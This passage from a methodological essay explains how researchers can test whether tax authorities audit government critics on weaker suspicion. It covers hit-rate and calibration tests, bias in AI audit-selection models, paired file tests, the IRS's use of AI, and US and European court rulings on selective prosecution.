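| | Critics | Neutral people | Allies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persecution of critics | 12%, 30% | 4%, 50% | 4%, 50% |
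| Protection of allies | 4%, 50% | 4%, 50% | 1%, 70% |
| Both | 12%, 30% | 4%, 50% | 1%, 70% |

If the researcher compares only critics and allies, the robust outcome test indicates a lower threshold for critics in every row. Comparing each of these groups with the neutral group distinguishes the three cases. Combining neutral people and allies as "non-critics" would make the cases harder to tell apart again, because protection of allies would raise the combined group's hit rate.

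The neutral people should be about as rich and prominent as the people they are compared with. Exporters, surgeons or sports stars who stay out of politics would suit better than a random sample of wage earners, and they also attract complaints and press attention. Neutral people may be hard to find where the government expects public figures to praise it, because officials there may treat silence as opposition.

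A change of government provides a further check because it turns many allies into critics while the neutral group stays neutral. If the audit rate of the old government's allies rises only to the neutral group's level, and their hit rate falls to that group's level, they have probably just lost their protection. If their audit rate then climbs well above the neutral group's while their hit rate drops below the neutral group's, the new government may be persecuting them. The researcher should classify business owners by their allegiance before the election, because they often switch their support to the winners soon afterwards.

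## Testing audits selected by software or an AI system

A tax office that selects cases by computer may have its suspicion threshold on file, so a researcher may not need to infer it from the audits and their results. A model gives each taxpayer a score, often an estimate of the chance of a violation, and a program picks the cases whose scores reach a cut-off. If the office logs the scores and the cut-off, a researcher can look up whether critics faced a different cut-off and whether anyone added names to the list by hand.

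A log also helps with the problem of hidden information, because a fully automatic program can act only on its inputs, and the office can store all of them.

### One cut-off, two thresholds

Using the same cut-off for everyone doesn't hold them to the same standard if the same score corresponds to different levels of risk in different groups. Suppose a program audits everyone with a score of at least 40%. Among the cases that scored 40%, auditors find violations by 40 of 100 non-critics but only 20 of 100 critics. In terms of true risk, the program's threshold is therefore 40% for non-critics and 20% for critics.

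A score is calibrated by group if, at every score s,

Pr(violation | score = s, critic) = Pr(violation | score = s, non-critic) = s

The 20-point gap in the example has a standard error of 6.3 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 8 to 32 points. All 200 cases were at the cut-off, so the comparison includes only marginal cases and can't be distorted by stronger cases further up the scale.

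Gaebler and Goel count applying one cut-off to miscalibrated scores as a double standard, even if nobody intended it. The miscalibration might come from a misleading warning sign, such as foreign transfers, which are poor evidence against human rights groups. Gaebler and Goel add that statistical evidence of a double standard can support legal claims of either intentional or unintentional discrimination.

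Suppose the same check at higher scores gives these results:

| Score | Hit rate of non-critics | Hit rate of critics |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 20% |
| 60% | 60% | 40% |
| 80% | 80% | 60% |

To hold critics to the 40% standard, the program would need a cut-off of 60% for them. But then the tax office would have to keep a list of the government's critics, which could do more harm than the faulty score. It is usually better to find the input that causes the error and correct it.

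A calibrated score can also hide a double standard if the model leaves out information that would clear innocent people. Suppose 200 critics each score 40%, and 80 of them have broken the rules. If the model also used their audited accounts, 100 of them would score 75% and the other 100 would score 5%. The program audits all 200, but with the better model it would have audited only the first 100. A researcher can look for this by adding the missing information to the model and checking whether critics' scores spread out more than other people's.

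Calibration checks become harder when officials choose which high-scoring cases to audit. Suppose a model gives 200 critics and 200 non-critics the same 40% chance of a violation, and each group includes 80 violators. Officials audit every critic but drop the 100 non-critics whose cases look weakest, including 20 violators. The hit rate is then 40% for critics and 60% for non-critics, so the model's scores seem wrong even though they were accurate. The office's log should therefore record what officials did with each case. In this example, it would show that they audited all the critics but only half the non-critics with the same score.

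### Racial disparities in US tax audits

The most detailed study of how a tax agency's selection system treats different groups is about race. Elzayn and colleagues found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others, even though the agency doesn't record race. The researchers therefore used each taxpayer's first name, surname and neighbourhood to calculate a probability b that the person was Black. They then estimated the gap in audit rates in two ways.

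In one method, each taxpayer counts towards the Black audit rate in proportion to b. If Y is 1 for an audited taxpayer and 0 for anyone else,

estimated audit rate of Black taxpayers = (sum of b × Y) / (sum of b)

The rate for other taxpayers uses 1 − b in place of b. The two rates were 1.24% and 0.43%, a gap of 0.81 percentage points. The other method, which fits a straight line to the audit rate as b rises from 0 to 1, gave a gap of 1.34 points.

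A researcher who can only guess which taxpayers are critics, perhaps from social media posts, could use the same two methods. Suppose an authority audits 12% of critics and 4% of non-critics. Of 10,000 taxpayers, 1,000 have an 80% chance of being a critic and 9,000 have a 10% chance. The expected audit rates in these two groups are 10.4% and 4.8%. The weighted method gives 7.4% for critics and 4.9% for non-critics. This gap is far too small because the method treats many non-critics as partly critics. The line rises by 5.6 points as the probability of being a critic rises by 0.7, so it rises by 8 points over the full range, which is the true gap. But the line would overstate the gap if the authority also tended to audit non-critics who merely looked like critics.

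Elzayn and colleagues used North Carolina voter records, which gave the race of about 2.5 million taxpayers, to check whether each method overestimated or underestimated the gap. The weighted estimate was too low and the linear estimate was too high, so they treat the two as lower and upper bounds on the true gap.

To explain the gap, the researchers also needed to know about violations by people the IRS had not chosen to audit. They used the agency's random audits as a sample of all EITC claimants, ranked the claimants in different ways and selected the top 1.45%, the share that the IRS actually audited. Some rankings used the findings of the random audits, which no agency could know in advance. Others used predictions based on tax returns and other government records.

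| How claimants are selected | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest overclaimed credits, predicted | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Largest overclaimed credits, known | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest total underreported tax, predicted | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest total underreported tax, known | 0.74% | 1.63% |

The choice of target reversed the disparity. The largest overclaims of credits mostly involved children whom the taxpayer wasn't entitled to claim, an error more common among Black claimants. The largest amounts of underreported tax mostly came from hidden business income, and the claimants who hid the most were disproportionately not Black. When the target was overclaimed credits, prediction errors widened the gap from 1.1 points to 1.8.

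Elzayn and colleagues also examined a real IRS risk flag for wrongly claimed children. Among claimants whose children were eligible, the flag wrongly picked out 5% of Black claimants and 3% of others. They reasonably treat this as a source of the disparity. But their rounded figures imply that the flag was right about roughly 64% of the Black claimants it picked out and 50% of the others, so an outcome test would not indicate a lower threshold for Black claimants. Innocent members of a group can face more false alarms simply because more of the group resembles past violators, so a researcher should report both the share of innocent people flagged and the share of flags that were right.

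### What carries over to political groups

A model can select a government's critics for audit even if it has no information about politics. If many of the critics are campaign groups with foreign donors, a model that predicts errors in reporting foreign donations will select a lot of them. A model that predicts total unpaid tax might select building firms instead. Both models could be perfectly calibrated. The researcher should find out who chose the outcome to predict and when, and use data from random audits to simulate who would have been selected if the model had predicted other outcomes.

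Practical reasons can also influence that choice. In the American study, an audit of an EITC claimant with substantial business income cost the IRS about $370, compared with $23 for other claimants. An authority could similarly argue that it looks for foreign-donation errors because they are cheap to check.

The findings on race are less useful for judging whether political targeting is intentional. The IRS's process was largely automatic and did not use race as an input, so Elzayn and colleagues are confident that it treated Black and other EITC claimants with identical returns the same way. A tax office can easily find out who criticises the government, so a researcher would have to inspect the inputs before drawing the same conclusion about politics.

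The same team nearly had the data for a political study, since many states' voter records list party registration, but it excluded voting and party information from all its analyses. No published study appears to check whether any tax agency's scores are calibrated for critics and non-critics.

### How a model learns from earlier targeting

Developers often train a model on past audits to identify which features went with violations. But the data from those audits omit violations by people the authority never audited. Suppose there are 1,000 critics and 1,000 non-critics, and 10% of each group have broken the rules. The authority targeted critics in the past, so it audited 300 of them and only 50 non-critics, without regard to risk within either group. It found 30 violations by critics and 5 by non-critics.

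If the developers count everyone without a recorded violation as compliant, the model learns a violation rate of 3% for critics and 0.5% for non-critics, so it will score critics six times as high. If the authority then shares out 350 audits in proportion to the scores, 300 will go to critics, as before, and the old policy will continue even if the officials who started it have left.

Training the model only on audited people would fix this example, because the violation rate is 10% in both sets of audits. It wouldn't help if auditors had invented violations by critics or searched their affairs more thoroughly. If officials used to audit critics on weak suspicion, the audited critics will have a low hit rate, so a model with little other information may score critics too low, reversing the old bias.

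Choosing some audits at random limits all of these errors except those that come from the auditors. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) used real IRS data to test ways of choosing audits over repeated rounds, retraining the model on each round's results. Always choosing the returns with the highest predicted underreporting brought in a lot of money but gave badly biased estimates of how much the whole population underreported. Adding even a small share of random audits greatly reduced the bias but was not guaranteed to eliminate it.

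They therefore designed a method in which the riskiest returns are the likeliest to be audited, but every return has some known chance p of selection. For violations, the estimate would be

estimated violation rate = (sum of 1/p over the violations found) / (number of taxpayers)

A violation by someone with a 1 in 50 chance of selection counts as 50 violations, because about 49 similar cases went unaudited. If the government's allies had low scores only because nobody used to audit them, the violations found among them would gradually correct the scores. With this weighting, though, one lucky find can change the estimate a lot, especially in a small group.

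At the time of that study, the IRS trained one of its main scores for individual returns on random audits alone, so that the score wouldn't reflect whom the agency used to target. Some newer IRS models use neither random nor ordinary audit results, according to TIGTA's *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results* (2025). They learn the usual relationships between entries on current tax returns and flag returns that don't fit. But an unusual return may be correct, and a campaign group's finances may look odd next to those of ordinary firms.

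TIGTA recommended using past audit results to improve these models, and the IRS agreed, subject to staffing. This would probably make the models more accurate, but it could also carry the effects of earlier targeting into them. Random audits would provide the safest results to use, but the IRS has been cutting back on them.

### Changing only the politics in a file

A researcher can run a model that selects audits on a taxpayer's file, change only the signs of the taxpayer's political opinions, and run it again. This experiment is difficult with human officials. Researchers have long tested employers similarly by sending them matching job applications under different names.

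Suppose a researcher prepares two versions of each of 1,000 files. One says that the owner wrote newspaper columns attacking the government, and the other says the columns were about gardening.

| Result | Files |
|---|---|
| Model selects both versions | 80 |
| Model selects only the critic's version | 30 |
| Model selects only the gardener's version | 10 |
| Model selects neither version | 880 |

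The model selects 11% of the critics' versions and 9% of the gardeners'. Because each file has both versions, only the 40 files with different results matter. If politics had no effect, each of these would be equally likely to be selected in either version, and a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would happen only about 0.2% of the time. With two unrelated sets of 1,000 files, the same 2-point gap could easily be due to chance.

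The gardening column is included because any added sentence might change the result. A third version, with columns praising the government, would help distinguish persecution of critics from protection of allies. Language models can give different answers to the same file, so the researcher should run each version several times and vary the wording.

Paired tests miss any effect of politics that works through other details in the file. Suppose a model adds 20 points to the score of any organisation with foreign grants, which 60% of critics and 5% of non-critics receive. This raises critics' scores by 12 points on average and non-critics' by 1 point. A researcher who changes only the newspaper columns will find no effect, because the grants are the same in both versions. A calibration check would detect the problem if foreign grants don't predict violations, because critics would have a lower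 hit rate than non-critics with the same score.

Holding the grants fixed can hide discrimination, much as adjusting for neighbourhood can hide redlining. But changing them as well can make a legitimate response to the grants look political, since a large foreign transfer may be real evidence of a violation. It seems best to run both versions and report the results separately.

The American race study shows that a paired test can miss large racial disparities. If race isn't an input, changing a taxpayer's recorded race can't change the result, so the IRS's automatic selection of EITC claimants would pass the test. But the same system audited Black claimants at at least roughly three times the rate of other claimants.

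No one seems to have published a paired test of whether a tax agency's selection system, or a language model that recommends whom to audit, responds to political opinion. Much of the research on political bias in language models has them answer opinion questions, but a model's answers about taxation or immigration are weak evidence of how it would treat two tax files that differ only in the taxpayer's political opinions.

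### AI in audit selection at the IRS

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, counted 126 uses of AI at the IRS in June 2025, compared with the 10 the agency reported in August 2022. Of the 126, 43 concerned tax compliance and fraud, and 18 of those were in operation. By December 2025 the total had reached 225, according to ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* (2026). The IRS has paid the software company Palantir $1.8 million to test three AI models for selecting cases, according to a Tax Notes report cited by Money.

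In most of the compliance uses, the AI produces a score or recommendation and an official decides whether to open an audit or investigation, so a test of the scores alone would miss the official's decision. Some selection is more automatic. Elzayn and colleagues report that about three quarters of the EITC returns the IRS audited for 2014 came from a programme that picked them without staff review.

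*What are your chances of being audited* (Sahadi, 2026) quotes former IRS officials who expect AI to make the agency better at finding violations. The IRS already tracks how many of its audits lead to no change in tax, and the remaining audits are roughly its hits. But critics are probably a small share of the people it audits, so the overall figure could improve while the hit rate for critics fell. In 2025 TIGTA found that the agency had no process for showing whether its AI models outperformed the methods they replaced, let alone whether they worked equally well for different groups.

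The records needed for such tests may not exist either. In 2026 TIGTA examined five AI systems that help the IRS choose its work. FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* reports that four had no documents showing how staff had tested the data. IRS managers said staff had made the checks but had not recorded them in a standard way. Two of the five also had no written assessment of their likely impact, according to ExecutiveGov, and the IRS promised to complete the missing assessments by November 2026. GAO found that the IRS's list of AI uses left out several tools meant to help build criminal cases, and that the team overseeing the IRS's use of AI had lost more than three quarters of its staff in 2025.

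The IRS is trying out AI in the later stages of potential fraud cases. Jim Clifford, an IRS director, described the pilot at a conference in November 2026, according to Contestability's *The IRS says an AI agent will "build a case"* (2026), a research note based on a news report. Other models would still flag suspicious returns. An AI agent, a program that can carry out a series of steps by itself, would then help build the case, and a person would make the decision.

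With a tool like this, political bias could arise after the scoring. An agent that searched critics' records more thoroughly than other people's would find more violations by critics, as in the earlier example of audits of unequal depth. The log would have to record every search the agent made, even those that found nothing. Paired tests would need more preparation, because an agent with internet access could look up a real taxpayer's opinions whatever the file said. A researcher could avoid this by inventing the taxpayers and controlling which web pages the agent can reach.

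## Deciding what a result justifies

A gap between critics and non-critics may be large enough to justify an inquiry but fall well short of what a court needs to hold an official responsible.

### From a gap to a probability

A gap is evidence of targeting only if it appears more often in agencies that target critics than in agencies that don't. By Bayes' rule,

odds of targeting after the result = odds before × (chance of the gap with targeting) / (chance of the gap without it)

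Suppose a gap this large appears in 80% of agencies that target critics and 20% of those that don't. A researcher who initially put the chance of targeting at 10% started with odds of 1 to 9. The gap is four times as likely with targeting, so the odds rise to 4 to 9, or a probability of about 31%, which means the agency still probably isn't targeting critics. The same gap would raise an initial probability of 1% to about 4%, and one of 50% to 80%.

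The prior has to come from something other than the gap, such as earlier court rulings against the agency or a former official's testimony. Readers will disagree about the prior, so it helps to show the result for several.

The 20% in this example is not a p-value. A p-value reflects only chance, and the gap in the one-threshold account came from neither chance nor targeting. How often agencies that don't target critics show such a gap depends mainly on how often critics have unusual risks, attract baseless complaints and so on. Nobody seems to have measured this for tax agencies.

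False alarms matter even more when a researcher screens many agencies. Suppose 10 of 100 agencies target critics, and a test flags 80% of those 10 and 5% of the other 90. It would correctly flag 8 agencies, wrongly flag 4 or 5, and miss 2, so about 64% of its alerts would be correct. If only 2 of the 100 agencies targeted critics, about three quarters of the alerts would be false.

Repeating the test on the next year's records would remove most false alarms caused by chance, but not those caused by an unusual risk distribution.

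### An inquiry or a punishment

How probable targeting must be before it makes sense to act depends on the harm each mistake would do. Let p be the probability of targeting, M the harm of missing it and W the harm of acting wrongly. Acting is the better choice on average when

p × M > (1 − p) × W, or equivalently p > W / (W + M)

If missing real targeting is five times as harmful as holding a needless inquiry, an inquiry is worthwhile when the probability of targeting is above about 17%, so 31% is enough. Punishing an official requires a probability of guilt above 90% if punishing an innocent official is nine times as bad as leaving a guilty one unpunished. People who review agencies therefore need a suspicion threshold too, and they should use the same one whichever party is in power.

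The result also concerns the agency, not any individual. In the double-standard account of the invented records, 40 of the 120 audits of critics would have happened under the non-critics' threshold. Even if the double standard were certain, there would be a one in three chance that a critic chosen at random from the 120 would have been audited without it. The rates also don't show who lowered the threshold.

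An inquiry can look for further evidence of targeting in messages, selection notes and interviews. Suppose it finds that the agency's head asked for a list of critics, and that such requests occur in 30% of agencies that target critics but only 1% of others. The request is then 30 times as likely if the agency targets critics, so the odds of targeting rise from 4:9 to 120:9, a probability of 93%. Multiplying the odds this way is valid only if the two pieces of evidence are independent of each other, given whether the agency targets critics. An outcome test and a threshold test on the same records don't meet this condition, so multiplying their results would count mostly the same evidence twice.

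### Similar people whom prosecutors left alone

American courts ask for a different kind of evidence. In *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), defendants facing crack cocaine charges argued that prosecutors had selected them because they were black. The U.S. Supreme Court required proof of both a discriminatory effect and a discriminatory purpose, as it had in *Wayte*. To show the effect in a race case, defendants must identify similar people of another race whom the government did not prosecute. They need credible evidence of such people even to obtain the government's documents, and the *Armstrong* defendants had not produced it.

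Hit rates alone don't meet this requirement, because they describe only the people the authority audited. In the double-standard account of the invented records, the authority audited critics with a 20% risk but left 800 non-critics with the same risk unaudited. In the one-threshold account, there were no such non-critics, because everyone left unaudited had a 5% risk. The evidence *Armstrong* requires would therefore distinguish the two accounts.

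The government usually holds this evidence, so a defendant may need the documents to gain the right to see them. McAdams (1998), in *Race and Selective Prosecution*, criticises the rule but recognises that any standard of evidence trades one type of error against another. In traffic policing, the evidence may not exist. A document in *US v. Moore* quotes a federal appeals court as saying that the county in an earlier case kept no record of drivers whom police had not stopped, and that such data would "likely be impossible to track".

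Tax offices are in a better position, because they hold returns from people they didn't audit. Random audits or a log of risk scores could identify non-critics who looked just as suspicious as the audited critics. In the Tea Party case, the inspector general came close to this kind of evidence by sampling applications that the IRS had not sent for review.

A comparison may not prove much if it includes only a few government supporters. Suppose 60 people took part in a tax fraud, four of them government supporters, and prosecutors charged 20, none of them supporters. If prosecutors had chosen 20 people at random, they would have left out all four supporters about 19% of the time.

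### When officials had good grounds

An authority can apply a double standard and still have good grounds for every case it opens against a critic. For example, it might act against critics when the risk of a violation is 60%, but against everyone else only when it is 90%. US law on retaliatory arrests makes it hard for critics to win claims over this kind of treatment.

The leading case is *Nieves v. Bartlett* (2019). Police arrested Russell Bartlett for disorderly conduct and resisting arrest at a winter sports festival in Alaska. He said one officer then told him, "bet you wish you would have talked to me now." The Supreme Court held that his retaliation claim failed because the officers had probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe he had committed an offence.

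The Court allowed a narrow exception for people who present objective evidence that police had not arrested others in a similar position who didn't engage in the same sort of protected speech. Its example was a vocal critic of the police who is arrested for jaywalking at an intersection where jaywalking is common but rarely leads to arrest. Probable cause is little evidence of the officer's reasons in that case, just as a 90% hit rate is little evidence of an auditor's reasons when nearly everyone breaks the rule.

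*Gonzalez v. Trevino* (2024) concerned what evidence can satisfy the exception. Sylvia Gonzalez, a newly elected councillor in a small Texas town, had helped organise a petition to remove the city manager. After a council meeting the petition turned up in her binder, and she was later jailed for an evening on a charge of removing a government record. The district attorney dropped the charge. Gonzalez accepted that there was probable cause, but she had reviewed ten years of county data and found 215 felony indictments under the same law. Most concerned fake identity papers, and none was for taking a document like the petition.

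An appeals court had wanted examples of specific people who mishandled a petition without being arrested. The Supreme Court ruled that this requirement was too strict and that her survey was a permissible type of evidence. It left the lower courts to decide whether the survey was strong enough.

The survey counted charges but not how many people had taken such a document. If nobody else in the county did so in ten years, an even-handed policy would also have produced no charges against others. The Court reasoned that when a law is old and the conduct isn't new, officers have probably seen similar cases and made no arrest. Justice Samuel Alito, agreeing with the result, warned that a lack of earlier arrests may mean little if the conduct is novel or egregious, and that any arrest looks unique if described narrowly enough.

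The justices also disagreed about what other evidence can show that a plaintiff falls within the exception. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, would count the timing of an arrest and any irregular procedure. Alito would consider evidence of the officers' motives only after the plaintiff had met the exception by other means. That difference could decide the claim of a critic who has suggestive emails but no comparable cases.

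### A ban on requesting particular audits

A 1998 US statute, section 7217 in govinfo's *Internal Revenue Code*, makes it a crime for the president, the vice president, their staff and most cabinet-level officials to ask the IRS, directly or indirectly, to start or stop an audit of a particular taxpayer. The offence does not depend on comparing audits. An IRS employee who receives such a request must report it to TIGTA. Wilful violations and failures to report carry a fine of up to $5,000, up to five years in prison, or both.

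A prosecutor doesn't have to show that the taxpayer was innocent or that the IRS spared similar people. The ban covers asking the IRS to drop a friend's audit as well as asking it to target an opponent. Retirement Income Journal's *Lessons of Past Intra-Government Investigations* quotes the congressional staff's concern that political interference could harm "taxpayers' view of the tax system".

The statute has gaps. It exempts the attorney general, and it allows the Treasury secretary to make written requests that follow from a change in tax policy. It also applies only to requests about a particular taxpayer, so it might not cover an instruction to examine every charity with foreign donors, even if most of those charities were critics.

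The section's reach is in dispute. *Letter to DOJ et al* (2026), from the advocacy group Public Citizen, argues that a legal settlement preventing the IRS from routinely auditing the president's returns would violate the section. That reading of the section's purpose is reasonable, but a prosecutor would still need evidence that someone covered by the law had requested the end of an audit. Hit rates can't supply that evidence, though a sudden drop in the critics' hit rate could help investigators choose which months' messages to read.

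### Proving an ulterior purpose in Europe

Article 18 of the European Convention on Human Rights forbids governments from restricting rights for purposes the Convention doesn't allow. The European Court of Human Rights' main precedent is *Merabishvili v. Georgia* (2017). Merabishvili, a former prime minister, led Georgia's main opposition party when the authorities detained him in 2013, after a change of government. He alleged that they wanted first to remove him from politics and later to extract information from him.

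If a government has both a legitimate and an improper purpose, the European Court of Human Rights decides which was predominant. It requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, but this can come from several strong and consistent inferences, without a confession or a written order. The Court can also draw inferences against a government that fails to provide requested evidence without a good explanation. A tax authority that withheld its audit records might damage its case in Strasbourg, whereas under *Armstrong* the person complaining can lose for lack of those records.

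Merabishvili failed to prove to the European Court of Human Rights that the authorities had detained him mainly to remove him from politics. As with a benchmark test, the number of former ministers prosecuted could not show the motive on its own. The many prosecutions might have reflected a wish to harm their party, or real wrongdoing that nobody could pursue while they were in power. The Court noted that, of 35 former senior officials facing charges, 14 were in detention and 14 others were free on bail. It took this as a sign that the national courts were not simply following the government's wishes.

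His other allegation succeeded by nine votes to eight. He said officials had secretly taken him from his cell one night in December 2013 to question him about a former prime minister's death and a former president's finances. The government claimed the prison's security footage had been deleted automatically after 24 hours, although footage from road cameras was still available 20 days later. Two witnesses said they had heard an officer describe taking part, and investigators had not checked telephone records. The judges concluded that the detention had begun as part of a genuine criminal investigation, but that by then its main purpose was to obtain information.

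Authorities can breach Article 18 even when the person they punish has broken the rules. The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 18 of the Convention* (2026) describes the case of Miroslava Todorova, a Bulgarian judge who had breached her professional duties through delays. The Court still found that the main purpose of the sanctions was to punish her for her criticism, partly because dismissing her was exceptionally severe. But in a 2013 case over the Russian oil company Yukos, possible political motives were not enough to establish a breach, because the judges could not conclude that the defendants would otherwise have escaped conviction.

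The guide also treats an established pattern of misuse against government critics as relevant to later cases, much like a higher prior. A sound outcome test could help show such a pattern, but it wouldn't show which purpose predominated in one person's case.

### Rulings in 2025 and 2026

Recent decisions continue to rely on several facts taken together. In *Sytnyk v. Ukraine* (April 2025), listed in the European Court of Human Rights' *Article 18*, the Court found that the main purpose of a prosecution was to attack the defendant's integrity, not to prevent corruption as the government claimed. In a 2025 judgment on organisations linked to the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, the Court rejected Russia's claim that it was fighting money laundering and extremism. PILA's *Coordinated Measures Against Navalnyy-Linked Organisations Found Unlawful and Abusive* (2026) reports that the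 scale, coordination and combined effect of the measures showed that these stated aims were a pretext. According to Courthouse News, the Court reserves such findings for exceptional cases of clear misuse of power.

The most detailed recent ruling is *Kavala v. Türkiye (No. 2)*, which the Court's Grand Chamber decided by 15 votes to 2 on 25 August 2026. Bianet's *A comprehensive legal summary of the ECtHR Grand Chamber's judgment* explains how the judges concluded that Turkey had prosecuted, detained and convicted Osman Kavala, a human rights defender, mainly to punish and silence him. Prosecutors had reused the same facts under different charges. A court acquitted him in 2020 and ordered his release, but police detained him again the same day.

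The judges relied on the whole sequence of events. They accepted that hostile statements by senior officials could not by themselves prove an ulterior purpose, and they did not find that the government had directly instructed the courts. Several facts can together be strong evidence of an ulterior purpose even if each is only moderately more likely when there is one, as long as they don't all stem from one cause.

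The Court may find that a government violated a critic's rights without finding an improper motive. Strasbourg Observers (2026) discusses *Imanov v. Azerbaijan*, in which the Court found violations of free expression and private life but no violation concerning the state's motives. A researcher shouldn't treat such an outcome as proof that the motives were good.

### Writing up the test

A sound report starts with the definitions of a critic, the audit pool and a hit, and the date the researcher fixed them. It then gives the audit rate and hit rate for every group, with counts and confidence intervals. Readers need both rates to apply the robust outcome test.

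It should also show the results under rival definitions. Here are the invented records again, with some further invented details:

| Definition of a critic | Definition of a hit | Audit rates, critics and others | Hit rates, critics and others | 95% interval for the gap in hit rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public statements | Any violation | 12% and 4% | 30% and 50% | 10 to 30 points |
| Public statements | Penalty upheld on appeal | 12% and 4% | 20% and 40% | 11 to 29 points |
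| Public statements or opposition donations | Any violation | 9% and 3.8% | 42% and 47% | −3 to 15 points |

The gap remains under a stricter definition of a hit but mostly disappears when donors count as critics. The authority may be targeting people who speak out while treating donors like everyone else, or it may be targeting donors too, with enough high-risk cases among them to keep their hit rate up. Reporting only the top row would hide this uncertainty. Readers who saw only the bottom row could miss real targeting.

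The report should state the main assumption plainly enough for people who know the agency to check it. For the robust outcome test, it might say that the conclusion could be wrong if the agency had much better information about non-critics than about critics. The conclusion should be no broader than the evidence, which might support "the authority probably audited critics on weaker suspicion" but not "the minister ordered a campaign against them".

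Evidence about timing can be tested too. Suppose that on an average day of the year, 15% of critics had publicly attacked the government in the previous 60 days. If the authority ignored these attacks, about 18 of its 120 audits of critics would begin within 60 days after one. Chance would be a poor explanation for 30 such audits, because it would produce that many or more only about 0.3% of the time. The researcher would still need to compare audits within the same month, because critics may speak out most around the annual budget, when the authority also opens many audits.

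Finally, the report should describe who proposed each case, any instructions to staff, and where officials departed from their usual procedure. It should also list the records the authority refused to release, because a court or parliamentary committee may be able to obtain them.
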